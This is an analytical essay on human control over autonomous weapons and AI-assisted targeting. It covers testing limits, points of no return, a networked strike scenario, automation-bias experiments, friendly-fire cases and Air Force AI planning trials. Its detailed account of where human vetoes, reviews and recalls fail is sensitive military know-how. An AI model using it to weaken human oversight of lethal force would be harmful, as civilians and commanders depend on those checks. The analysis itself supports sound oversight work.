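Roorda's paradox is that commanders may put tighter limits on a sophisticated weapon than on a crude one. This depends on what they can learn about each. A simple weapon that homes in on a certain type of radar signal may be easy to fool, but a commander can learn what it will do. It is harder to predict how a weapon with perhaps millions of lines of code will respond to something its designers did not foresee.

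In the model, suppose the crude weapon wrongly matches 2 percent of civilian vehicles everywhere, while the sophisticated one wrongly matches 0.2 percent in the conditions its makers tested and 30 percent in some untested conditions. The sophisticated weapon is still safer on average if the chance of meeting those bad conditions is below about 6 percent. A commander who doesn't know whether that chance is 1 percent or 20 percent has a good reason to use it only in places that resemble the test range. This mostly resolves the paradox, because the extra restrictions are there because of what people don't know about the weapon, and better testing could justify relaxing them.

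It is less certain that commanders will impose tighter limits on complex weapons. Roorda first writes that they "could be inclined" to do so and then, in the conclusion, that a complex weapon will "invariably" lead to tighter limits. That depends on commanders recognising how little they understand the weapon. One of the threats to control that Kwik lists is that people trust a system too much and overestimate its accuracy. Commanders may come to trust a weapon in this way after it has performed perfectly on fifty missions, and under pressure they will be tempted to loosen the limits.

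### What testing can establish

Testing should replace trust with evidence, and it can for narrow claims. If a system inspects 300 civilian vehicles in independent trials with no false matches, its makers can be 95 percent confident that the false-match rate is below about 1 percent. That result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy who learns what the software looks for can deliberately change those conditions.

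More adaptable software makes it even harder to predict battlefield behaviour from test results. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. It covers AI agents that help run operations, rather than weapons. These agents pursue a goal by choosing their own sources and tools, and may remember earlier work. The review identified eight assumptions behind established tests, such as that a system behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. An agent that keeps a memory, for example, may change from one week to the next without anyone declaring it. An agent could therefore pass every required test, and the force using it could still lack good grounds for expecting the same behaviour in the field.

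AI agents are moving into phase 3, the choice of weapons and plans. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised rigorous testing. Planners can confine a drone to a set area on a map, but it is much less clear how to set comparable limits on software that selects intelligence reports on its own before recommending a strike.

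Richard and colleagues think testing could still support narrower claims if test methods mature, including claims about a "bounded mission envelope", a defined set of conditions in which a system may operate. They also want evidence to have an expiry condition and a named owner. For the weapon in the valley, one such claim might be that this software version recognises this type of launcher in daylight, on dry ground, with no similar civilian vehicles nearby. The planners could then turn each condition into a restriction. Permission to launch would lapse after the first snowfall or a software update, until the named owner had new test results.

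## Launch, the last human decision and weapons spread over a network

In phase 5 of NATO's cycle, the unit assigned the mission repeats the earlier steps in more detail. It gathers new intelligence, refines the targets and chooses among its own weapons, and a commander then approves the operation. Roorda identifies a point of no return in this phase, after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects. Whoever lets the process go past that point is the last person able to check that the result will be lawful and within orders, so Roorda thinks this decision deserves the closest scrutiny.

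### Where the point of no return falls

A sniper cannot take back a shot after pulling the trigger. The bullet reaches a target 600 metres away in about a second, so very little can change before it hits.

If users can reprogram a cruise missile in flight, the last point for a human decision comes after launch, when reprogramming stops being feasible. If the missile flies for an hour and accepts new instructions until five minutes before impact, people keep control for 55 minutes after launch. This control is useful only if somebody keeps watching the target and reports any changes.

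Roorda also considers a platform that staff have programmed to find and attack enemy tanks in a certain area. It fires when its sensors detect something that matches a tank in its database, perhaps three hours after take-off. People can't influence the platform after launch, so launch is the point of no return, and nobody makes a decision at the moment of firing. The person who launches it therefore has to anticipate events three hours ahead, compared with one second for the sniper.

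A loitering weapon circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Roorda does not discuss loitering weapons that people can recall, but the same test applies to them, and the point of no return is the last moment at which a recall still works. The final human decision may then be not to recall the weapon, which fits Roorda's wording because it covers a person who "performs (or does not perform)" an act.

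The operator can have little time to recall the weapon. Suppose it dives for 20 seconds once it has picked a target, a recall signal takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the weapon cannot pull out during the last 5 seconds. An operator who first learns of the target when the dive begins has 13 seconds to look, judge and send the signal. If the weapon sends back no picture, the operator can still stop it but cannot know when to.

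The enemy may also jam the link. If the weapon continues without it, the point of no return passes without a human decision, and the operator may not notice. Engineers can instead build the weapon to fly into empty ground unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. Jamming then stops the attack, but the enemy can defeat every such weapon with a jammer, which gives a force a reason to prefer the less controllable design.

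The UN talks on these weapons, held in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), have not settled the matter. Under the group's December negotiating draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that people can deactivate such weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A weapon with a self-destruct timer but no recall would meet that wording.

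### What dynamic targeting leaves to the last decision

The point of no return matters more when less review has come before it. In a deliberate strike on the ammunition depot, a board validates the target, the joint force commander later approves it, and the crew's mission builds on both decisions. Dynamic targeting involves the same functions but allows much less time for them.

The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces what happens to each function. Finding the target replaces the slow search for candidates at headquarters, and fixing its position and identity replaces the intelligence work of target development. The force then tracks the object so that the identification stays valid until the strike. The target step combines two decisions that the deliberate cycle keeps separate, the validation of the target and the commander's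 approval. A single cell often does all of this in quick succession. Under American doctrine, as Sari quotes it, staff might not describe such targets in the same detail before a strike.

Suppose a drone crew spots a rocket launcher that will probably drive off within twelve minutes. One officer with target engagement authority, rather than a board, has to decide whether the vehicle is a launcher, whether the rules of engagement permit the strike, whether the expected harm is acceptable and whether to fire. The officer makes all four judgements within minutes, probably from the same video, whereas in the depot strike someone not previously involved might have caught a mistake in the first judgement before anyone reached the last.

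In the ICRC blog post that contains the F-16 case, Ekelhof points out that the strategy, the rules of engagement and the national caveats apply equally to dynamic strikes. These limits establish that launchers are a permitted kind of target, but they don't help the officer decide whether a particular vehicle is a launcher, and the officer has lost most of the analysis that would have helped.

An autonomous weapon sent to hunt for launchers compresses the process further. Sari notes that its work resembles dynamic targeting far more than deliberate targeting, because it has to find, identify and strike individual objects that nobody located beforehand. The weapon compares each object with a stored profile, and a match counts as both validation and approval, the two decisions that the officer made in twelve minutes.

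### Who selects the target

Roorda denies that the weapon selects anything in such a case. People chose the kind of target, the area and the weapon, and a person decided to launch. On this view, anyone who says that the machine selects is looking only at the last few minutes of a long human process.

This answer conflates being responsible for a choice with making it. A commander who sends a platform to hunt tanks in a valley is responsible for the tank it destroys. But the commander chose only the type of target and the area, and the platform's software selected the particular tank. If an investigator asked why the platform hit that tank rather than the one behind it, the commander could only refer to the software.

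Much like Roorda, Sari describes selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in stages. People perform some of the stages and machines may perform others, so even an autonomous weapon never does all of the selecting. Sari and Roorda disagree about what remains to be done after launch.

Before an attack, its planners must check, as far as they feasibly can, that what they are about to hit is military. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

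1. gathering information about the possible target;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. deciding whether such a target is a military objective in law;
4. confirming that the particular object about to be hit is the one that the first three parts concern.

The fourth part is difficult because a commander who launches a weapon against a class of targets has no particular object to confirm yet. Sari concludes that people cannot complete the duty at launch, and that part of it remains open until the weapon has found its target. In support, Sari cites an appeal judgment of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the Dragomir Milošević case. The judges required an assessment of the specific incidents and refused to treat attacks as lawful based on the kind of zone where they took place.

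Roorda could reply that the duty is to do what is feasible, not to guarantee a result, a point Sari accepts. A commander with good evidence that the valley contains only enemy vehicles, and will contain nothing else for the next hour, may have done everything feasible before launch. If the valley stays as expected, whether Roorda or Sari is right makes no practical difference.

The disagreement matters when a farmer's lorry drives in after launch. Roorda would ask whether the commander should have foreseen the lorry and planned for it. Sari would also ask whether the weapon was good enough to check the lorry. Roorda has called it legally irrelevant whether machines can make such distinctions, but on Sari's argument it is relevant wherever civilians may turn up. Sari describes more accurately who does what, but Roorda's account is still useful to a commander because it identifies when a person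 must either be satisfied or hold back.

Sari's two main examples show how much the answer can depend on the weapon. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its signal, the same feature that put the target in the approved class, so a person's earlier legal judgement carries over quite directly. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb made by Rafael, can recognise targets by features that its software has learned from examples. These features are only proxies for the ones that matter in law, and may be poor ones. In normal use, the pilot assigns the bomb a particular target. According to its maker, the user's own policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and a later version might choose the substitute automatically. A change in policy or software could therefore allow the bomb to select a target that no person had assigned to it.

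In a 2026 paper that Sari discusses, the ICRC holds that only humans may make the legal judgements. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make them at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out in its area and period of operation. Sari objects that people cannot classify an object the weapon has not yet found. On Sari's reasoning, anyone who insists that no machine may take part in these judgements must conclude that no autonomous weapon is ever lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

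Sari draws the opposite conclusion and would allow a machine to perform all four parts of the duty if it does so reliably enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. This is more permissive than it sounds, because a force would judge both conditions itself, at least initially. But Sari adds that where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires them to do so, other things being equal. A force with a clear video link and a working recall therefore seems obliged to use them, because it could hardly say it had done everything feasible if nobody looked at the screen.

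Proportionality raises the same problem, since people cannot weigh the harm around a target before they know which target it is. Sari describes three possible solutions. The weapon can send its findings back to a person, which takes time. It can make the judgement itself, which Sari considers beyond current systems. Or it can avoid the judgement by breaking off the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby. Breaking off is the most cautious choice, but it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, because civilian objects are almost everywhere.

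The negotiators in Geneva have moved closer to Sari's description than to Roorda's. Under their December 2025 draft, a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person set the parameters of its targets. A version from June 2026, which Sari quotes, excludes a system only when the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". On 4 September the group adopted a report on its work, but *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, has the sceptical subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?"

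### One strike across a network

The weapons discussed so far are single objects that someone launches. In networked autonomy, linked sensors, software and weapons share the functions that produce autonomous behaviour, and no single machine performs them all.

Imagine that at 01:30 a commander permits up to four strikes on mobile rocket launchers in a valley until 06:00. The network may act on any vehicle its software scores at 0.90 or higher, and it fires unless somebody objects. At 03:10:00 a drone detects a vehicle and sends an image to a server. Within five seconds, the server's software has labelled it a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.93, and ranked it first of three possible targets. By 03:10:10 another program has assigned a launch vehicle 20 kilometres away. A watch officer at headquarters has 30 seconds to veto the strike but does nothing, and the munition launches at 03:10:40.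 It flies at 100 metres a second, switches on its own seeker for the last 2 kilometres, and hits at 03:14:00.

| Function | Who or what performs it | What a human fixed beforehand | What a human can still reverse | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The commander | Class of target, valley, closing time, limit of four strikes | The permission itself, though not for a munition in flight | 03:10:40 for this strike |
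| Detection | The drone's camera and software | Search area and sensitivity | The report of this vehicle | 03:10:05, when the server has processed it |
| Classification and ranking | Software on the server | Training images, the 0.90 threshold, the ranking rule | The label and the rank | 03:10:40 |
| Assignment and launch | A second program and the launch vehicle | Which munitions it may use, the 30-second veto, firing without approval | The choice of munition, or the strike | 03:10:40 |
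| Homing | The munition's seeker | What it looks for and how widely | The strike, if the launch crew sends an abort signal | 03:13:50, if the link works |

An investigator might start by looking for the operator responsible for this strike, and would find at least four candidates who could each truthfully deny having chosen the vehicle. The commander had never heard of it. An analyst was watching the drone's video but had no control over the munition. The watch officer could have vetoed the strike but never ordered it. The launch crew could have aborted it but saw only a set of coordinates.

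The search would also miss people who were not on duty. If whoever set the threshold at 0.90 had chosen 0.95, a vehicle with a score of 0.93 would not have appeared on the watch officer's screen. Somebody else gave the officer 30 seconds rather than three minutes and decided that silence would count as consent. These choices did more to determine what happened than anything the officer did that night. A defender of distributed control can fairly say that only an account of the whole process reveals them.

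Inspecting the machines one at a time would be no more helpful. The drone only observes. The server only produces labels and rankings, like a decision-support system. The munition flies to a position and homes in on what it finds there, much as existing missiles do. Sari distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons on the grounds that a human decision always comes between a decision-support system's output and any use of force. In this network, that decision depends on a setting. Changing it from "fire unless vetoed" to "fire only when approved" would require a person to choose each target, even with the same equipment.

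Negotiators have had to account for dispersed weapons in their definition. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, written for the March 2025 session, Article 36 objected to the phrase "an integrated combination" of weapons and technology because it could imply "that all functions must be contained in one physical unit", when in practice they may be more dispersed. If the definition covered only single units, a force could take its network outside it by keeping the server and the launcher in different buildings.

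The December 2025 draft refers to a "functionally integrated combination" instead. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair pointed out the added word to observers that January, but gives no reason for it. By June the draft had moved the word and described weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components". Sari takes the reference to components to mean that the autonomous functions may be spread over several parts of a system. The invented network would fit that description, because its parts together identify, select and engage a vehicle without human intervention. The draft is less clear about where such a system ends. If the same server also directs artillery and plans fuel deliveries, lawyers reviewing the weapon have to decide how much of the system to examine.

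### Where the single last decision breaks down

In the invented strike, Roorda's test would put the closest scrutiny on the launch crew, because they were able to stop the strike at 03:13:50, the last moment when anyone could. But they knew less about the vehicle than anyone else involved, so they had the least reason to act.

Each of the others had an earlier deadline for stopping the strike. Suppose the analyst watching the video sees a farmer climb out of the vehicle and start unloading pipes. Calling headquarters takes 60 seconds, passing the order to the launch crew takes another 40, and the abort signal takes 5, so the analyst has to notice the farmer by 03:12:05. At 03:12:15 the crew can still abort for more than a minute and a half, but the analyst, the only person who knows why they should, can no longer reach them in time. Two munitions in the air would mean two sets of these deadlines.

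One could adapt Roorda's idea to this by asking, for each person, when that person's knowledge could last affect the result. This is more useful than asking who pressed what, and a force could find the answer before an operation by timing its own messages in an exercise. But it means giving up the idea of a single central decision. Ekelhof doubts that there usually is one, and describes this kind of strike better. However, Ekelhof's alternative, which is to ask how the military organisation ensures control, also requires someone to connect the analyst, who has the knowledge, with the crew, who have the abort button, before 03:13:50.

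The network may also change after the commander has approved its use. If the nearest launch vehicle runs out of munitions, for example, the assignment program may switch to another whose warheads are twice as heavy. The estimate of civilian harm that the commander saw would then no longer apply, even though the class of target, the valley, the closing time and the number of strikes would all be as approved. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. It is doubtful whether a heavier warhead counts as a change of mission parameters at all, and Acheson reports that some observers were uneasy about the word "significantly".

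A change can also cause the munition to hit a different vehicle from the one the software classified. If the network sends the drone elsewhere at 03:11:00, nothing tracks the vehicle for the next two minutes and forty seconds. By the time the munition's seeker switches on and looks for the best match near the coordinates, the launcher may have left and a lorry may have taken its place. The munition would then destroy the lorry, even if the server had classified the launcher correctly and the seeker worked as designed. In a dynamic strike by people, continuous tracking is meant to prevent this. Here tracking stops because the program that manages the drones has no instruction to keep one over a target until impact.

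Perhaps nobody knows the state of the whole network either, so no one person has all the knowledge Roorda expects of whoever makes the last decision. In the invented strike, the analyst knows the situation, the launch crew know the munition, and an engineer somewhere knows which version of the classification software is running. The watch officer may know the rules but has to take the rest on trust. Several of them may also be relying on the same wrong label.

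Testing each component separately does not show how the components will perform together. A force with three types of drone, four versions of the classifier and five munitions can test all twelve components, but the network could combine them in 60 ways. A classifier that did well with one drone's daylight camera may do badly with another's thermal images. If the assignment program chooses the combination during the night, the commander cannot know at 01:30 which of the 60 will be used, or whether anyone has tested it.

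Taken strictly, Roorda's rule would forbid the strike, because nobody knows enough to be convinced that it will be lawful. A defender of distributed control might answer that the organisation as a whole had the knowledge, but that knowledge gives no control over the strike until it reaches a person who can act on it or a program that someone has set to stop the strike in response. At Minab, the American system reportedly held the right information too, and the missile still hit the school.

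A force could build its network so that one named officer sees the live video, the versions of all the components and the expected harm, and holds the abort control. Any substitution after approval would cancel the permission for that strike. If the link or tracking failed, the munition would steer into empty ground. The network would then again have a last human decision, made by someone with grounds to either proceed or abort. Some launchers would escape while the officer looked. One officer might manage a strike every ten minutes, but a force that wanted forty at once would have to find more officers or go back to approving only the class.

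## Whether several human checks add up to control

Defenders of distributed control expect later stages to catch what earlier ones miss. If an analyst overlooks a playground, a lawyer, a weapons specialist or the aircrew may still notice it. Safety researchers call this social redundancy, because people back one another up as duplicate parts do in a machine. In *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, Bakx (2010) applies the idea to Apache attack helicopters, whose two pilots may face an enemy that is hard to recognise.

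A second reviewer adds much protection only if the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake does not make the next person's more likely. Each reviewer also needs evidence that could show the target is wrong, enough time to examine it, and both the formal authority and the practical ability to stop the strike.

### What three checks are worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose three people review every target in turn, and each misses 10 percent of the bad ones, such as a school listed as a barracks. If their mistakes are independent, one in every 1,000 bad targets gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

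Now suppose that 5 percent of the bad targets rest on a faulty record that all three reviewers trust. Nobody catches those, although the reviewers do as well as before on the rest:

*Share that gets through = 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1 percent*

Three reviewers who trust the same record would pass 51 bad targets in 1,000 instead of one. Adding two more who trust that record would lower the share only to about 5.0 percent. But if one of the original three consults a separate source and catches 90 percent of the cases with a faulty record, the share falls to about 0.6 percent without extra staff. The Chinese embassy in Belgrade had no such protection, because the no-strike data had the same gap as the maps.

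An auditor who tested these reviewers one at a time could easily overlook the problem. Each would miss 14.5 percent of bad targets (the 5 percent with a faulty record and a tenth of the rest). Three independent reviewers with that failure rate would let through about 0.3 percent, but these three let through 17 times as many. The auditor would discover this only by comparing which targets each reviewer missed.

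Extra checks also block valid targets. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently reject 10 percent of valid targets, only 73 percent pass all three reviews. A commander who loses more than a quarter of valid targets this way has a reason to remove a check.

### How long each reviewer has

As a second illustration, suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets a day and has 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 reviewer-minutes per target. If three people check each target, each has 4.8 minutes, assuming they spend the whole shift reviewing, with no breaks, meetings or time to consult colleagues.

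A similar number of strikes took place on the first day of the Iran war, but they followed months of planning. The example is closer to a headquarters that receives 1,000 new targets a day from software.

A reviewer with 4.8 minutes can read a short file and compare the coordinates with an image, but doesn't have time to request a new image and wait for it. One Israeli officer reported spending far less time, 20 seconds, on each of Lavender's suggestions. The headquarters would need 42 people or a limit of 480 targets a day to give each of the three reviewers ten minutes per target.

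When haste makes each reviewer miss more bad targets, the share that gets past all of them grows by a larger factor. If haste triples each reviewer's miss rate from 10 to 30 percent, the share of bad targets that gets past three independent reviewers rises 27-fold, from 0.1 to 2.7 percent.

The reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. They could spend two minutes per check on 900 routine targets, leaving 30 minutes per check for the other 100. This is sensible as long as somebody can tell which 100 need the attention. A building with a ten-year-old label may look routine and so get only two minutes per check.

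### What the experiments measured

Reviewers with little time may rely on the software's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, often instead of looking for other information. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

In a 2022 survey, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the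 first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer does not necessarily mean trusting the adviser too much. On average, participants had classified barely half of the practice aircraft correctly, about as well as guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

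*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up with participants closer to the people who will do this work. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to verify the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. These percentages are low partly because the AI was right in some of the trials. When its advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, according to the researchers' statistical model.

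Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have shown it. The cadets were volunteers from one course and took the test three years after the civilians. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but people who choose West Point may differ from those who don't in other ways.

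Both groups seem to have rejected correct advice far more often, in about 44 percent of trials for cadets and 45 percent for civilians. These figures are probably too high, because the study appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. With five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in 44 percent of rounds, the 236 cadets would have had about 519 trials with an AI adviser, and the study counts 516. A cadet who gave the right answer, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

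The measure of automation bias has the opposite weakness, because it counts only changed answers and so misses a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI and felt confirmed by it. In a chain of checks, a mistake the cadet shares with the AI matters as much as one the cadet adopts from it.

Participants in both studies also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. An officer who opens a map on which software has already marked a vehicle as hostile has no earlier answer to defend, so the experiments may understate automation bias in a headquarters. They also suggest a simple precaution, having at least one reviewer identify the object from the image before seeing the software's label.

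Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Reviewers in a headquarters would also be told by someone else how well a system had been tested, and a mistaken assurance would mislead all of them in the same direction.

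More accurate software may not make people better at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid can still give a better overall result. If it is wrong in 1 percent of cases and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, mistakes get through in 0.5 percent of cases. If a less accurate aid is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the reviewer catches 90 percent of its mistakes, they get through in 1 percent of cases. But the reviewer of the more accurate aid contributes much less than their formal role would suggest.

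Cadets who work alone for a few seconds are a poor model of a targeting board, where experienced people can question one another. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023 what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but did not examine whether they notice its mistakes. The bias could be worse in a real headquarters, since stress tends to increase it. Kahn and colleagues also warn that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual officers to be sceptical would not help much against such a requirement.

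### Friendly fire in 1994 and 2003

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, was responsible for both flights.

Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), later reviewed the military's inquiry. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes a chain of failures from the task force's headquarters to the cockpit. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey ask why the controls at each level did not work. Together, the two accounts describe at least seven safeguards that could have prevented the attack.

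| Safeguard | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on other aircraft entering the zone before fighters had searched it | Commanders had exempted the helicopters, but nobody told the fighter pilots | Information |
| Electronic identification | One query found the wrong code. Another showed a friendly reply for about a second, then none | Reliable information |
| AWACS controllers | Crew members knew that the helicopters had flown into the zone, but nobody warned the fighters | Clear responsibility |
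| An experienced "shadow crew" on the AWACS | One member was taking a break and the other had gone to the rest area | Attention |
| Visual identification | Each pilot made a single pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings | Time and information |
| Confirmation by the second pilot | The second pilot radioed "tally two", meaning two helicopters in sight, and the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Iraqi | Independence |
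| An officer on the AWACS with authority to stop the attack | The officer expected the pilots to ask for guidance, but they fired without doing so | Power to stop the strike in practice |

Several of the safeguards depended on the same false belief, so the system was less safe than someone counting them would have thought. The fighter pilots had heard repeatedly that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone, so they had little reason to doubt that the shapes below them were Hinds, the Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew, or to ask what "tally two" meant.

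Scott Snook, who wrote a book about the shootdown, calls faith in overlapping human checks the "fallacy of social redundancy". When everyone is responsible for noticing a problem, each person may leave it to somebody else. In extreme cases, adding a second reviewer can let more bad targets through. If one careful reviewer working alone misses 10 percent of bad targets, but two reviewers who rely on each other miss 35 percent each, the pair lets through about 12 percent even if their mistakes are independent.

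Snook also describes "practical drift", in which everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. The AWACS crews normally did not hand helicopters over to the controller in charge of the zone, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near its edge. This seemed safe until the day the helicopters flew deep into the zone. By then the controller still tracking them no longer knew where they were, and the controller responsible for the area did not know about them.

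Supervision from above had a similar blind spot. The task force commander also flew F-16s and saw the helicopters' schedules in that squadron's briefings. Leveson and colleagues explain that the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to obtain the schedules, but the commander assumed that every squadron had the same information, which the F-15 squadron did not.

The pilots were largely responsible for the lack of time. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat to the fighters and that the rules existed partly to slow such encounters down. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction from the AWACS to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. The officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack on the Black Hawks, but it was of little use if pilots fired before asking.

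Within a day of the shootdown, commanders added the helicopters' flight times to the daily order for aircrews. This corrected a false assumption that several safeguards relied on. An eighth safeguard based on the old schedule would have failed along with the other seven.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe contributed to the shootdowns. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that started with an error in an automated aid. Organisational practice favoured the automated settings, which made the error more dangerous.

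In 1994, people spread the false belief through schedules and briefings, whereas in the Patriot cases an automated system produced the first error. A crew whose screen shows an incoming missile has a strong reason to fire quickly. A second operator looking at the same screen is hardly an independent check, and the people who chose the default settings are not present.

Investigators study disasters, not the strikes that somebody called off in time. These cases therefore show that many checks can fail together, but not how often they do.

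### When software makes the first cut

Suppose a program scores 40 enemy supply sites and shows a targeting board the top five. Analysts study them for an hour, a lawyer removes one, a specialist proposes a smaller bomb for another, and the commander picks two. A dozen people may have used their judgement, but none of them could have chosen any of the other 35 sites.

One of those might be a rail bridge with nobody living nearby, and destroying it would stop just as many shells. The law requires attackers who can choose between military objectives of similar value to take the one likely to endanger civilians least. The board cannot make that comparison if the bridge is not on its list.

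The board can still reject any of the five sites, so the program's ranking does not by itself prevent people from catching a bad target. Whether they catch it depends on the evidence they see. If the program also generated the summary that all twelve people read, and the summary omitted a report that families had moved into one of the buildings, nobody is likely to raise the problem. Because the twelve reviews rely on the same incomplete summary, they amount to a single failed check on that problem.

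Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human at the end of such a process may provide only the "nominal appearance of meaningful human control". People did decide earlier what the program should count as a supply site and that the board should see five sites rather than fifteen. A defender of distributed control can count those decisions as human control, but the people who made them may have known nothing about this town or this operation.

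The number of people involved is therefore weak evidence of how much control they have. Better evidence would be how often each reviewer stopped or changed a strike, and whether the reason came from outside the software. A reviewer who never stops anything might be receiving perfect files or approving them unread. A force could find out which by planting known bad targets in the queue during exercises and recording who catches them. The targets that everyone misses could also reveal errors that the reviewers share.

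### Whether software gives people more time to judge

Ekelhof warns of a loss of control, but also argues that software might increase control by giving people a better understanding of the battlefield. This second argument now has some experimental support.

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH that compared planning with and without AI tools. The second, held that summer, focused on choosing a weapon for an identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without it, with accuracy on par with people's.

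Major General Robert Claude, who took part, gave a more mixed account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's options were workable. For example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Claude thought a person would have to keep checking its options for the foreseeable future.

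The third experiment, in September 2025, produced stronger results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's Air Force account of the experiment, reports that the software drew up plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 percent were valid, compared with 48 percent of those drawn up by people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives some reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately set unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress, some participants were quite junior, and the company behind the best tool had carefully prepared the data. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

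These results are good evidence that software can draft plans faster than people and, in difficult conditions, draft better ones. They don't show that people caught more bad targets, because the published scores measure whether a plan would work, and a workable plan can still have a bad target, such as a school.

More options can also mean more checking. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking one tool's solutions at 30 seconds each would take more than 50 hours. The software saves time only if people can safely ignore most of its solutions, which again means that the software makes the initial selection.

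The commander decides whether people use the saved time for judgement. Suppose the 20 reviewers from the earlier illustration also prepare the files, and each target takes 20 minutes to prepare and 10 to check. They can handle 480 targets a day. If software cuts preparation to 2 minutes, the commander can keep the number at 480 and allow 28 minutes of checking per target, or keep the 10-minute check and approve up to 1,200 targets a day. The second choice adds no scrutiny per target and, if the share of mistakes stays the same, leads to two and a half times as many mistaken strikes.

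Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in the experiments, told Henley that AI could free time for "the human aspects of warfare". Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force team, welcomed the chance to "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously" (a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). The public results do not show how commanders would divide the saved time between these two uses in a war.

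Some evidence suggests that advice from software can correct human mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds. When those with the most background in AI changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the new answer was right nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with only about half the time for those with the least. People can also cause a disaster by ignoring a correct machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

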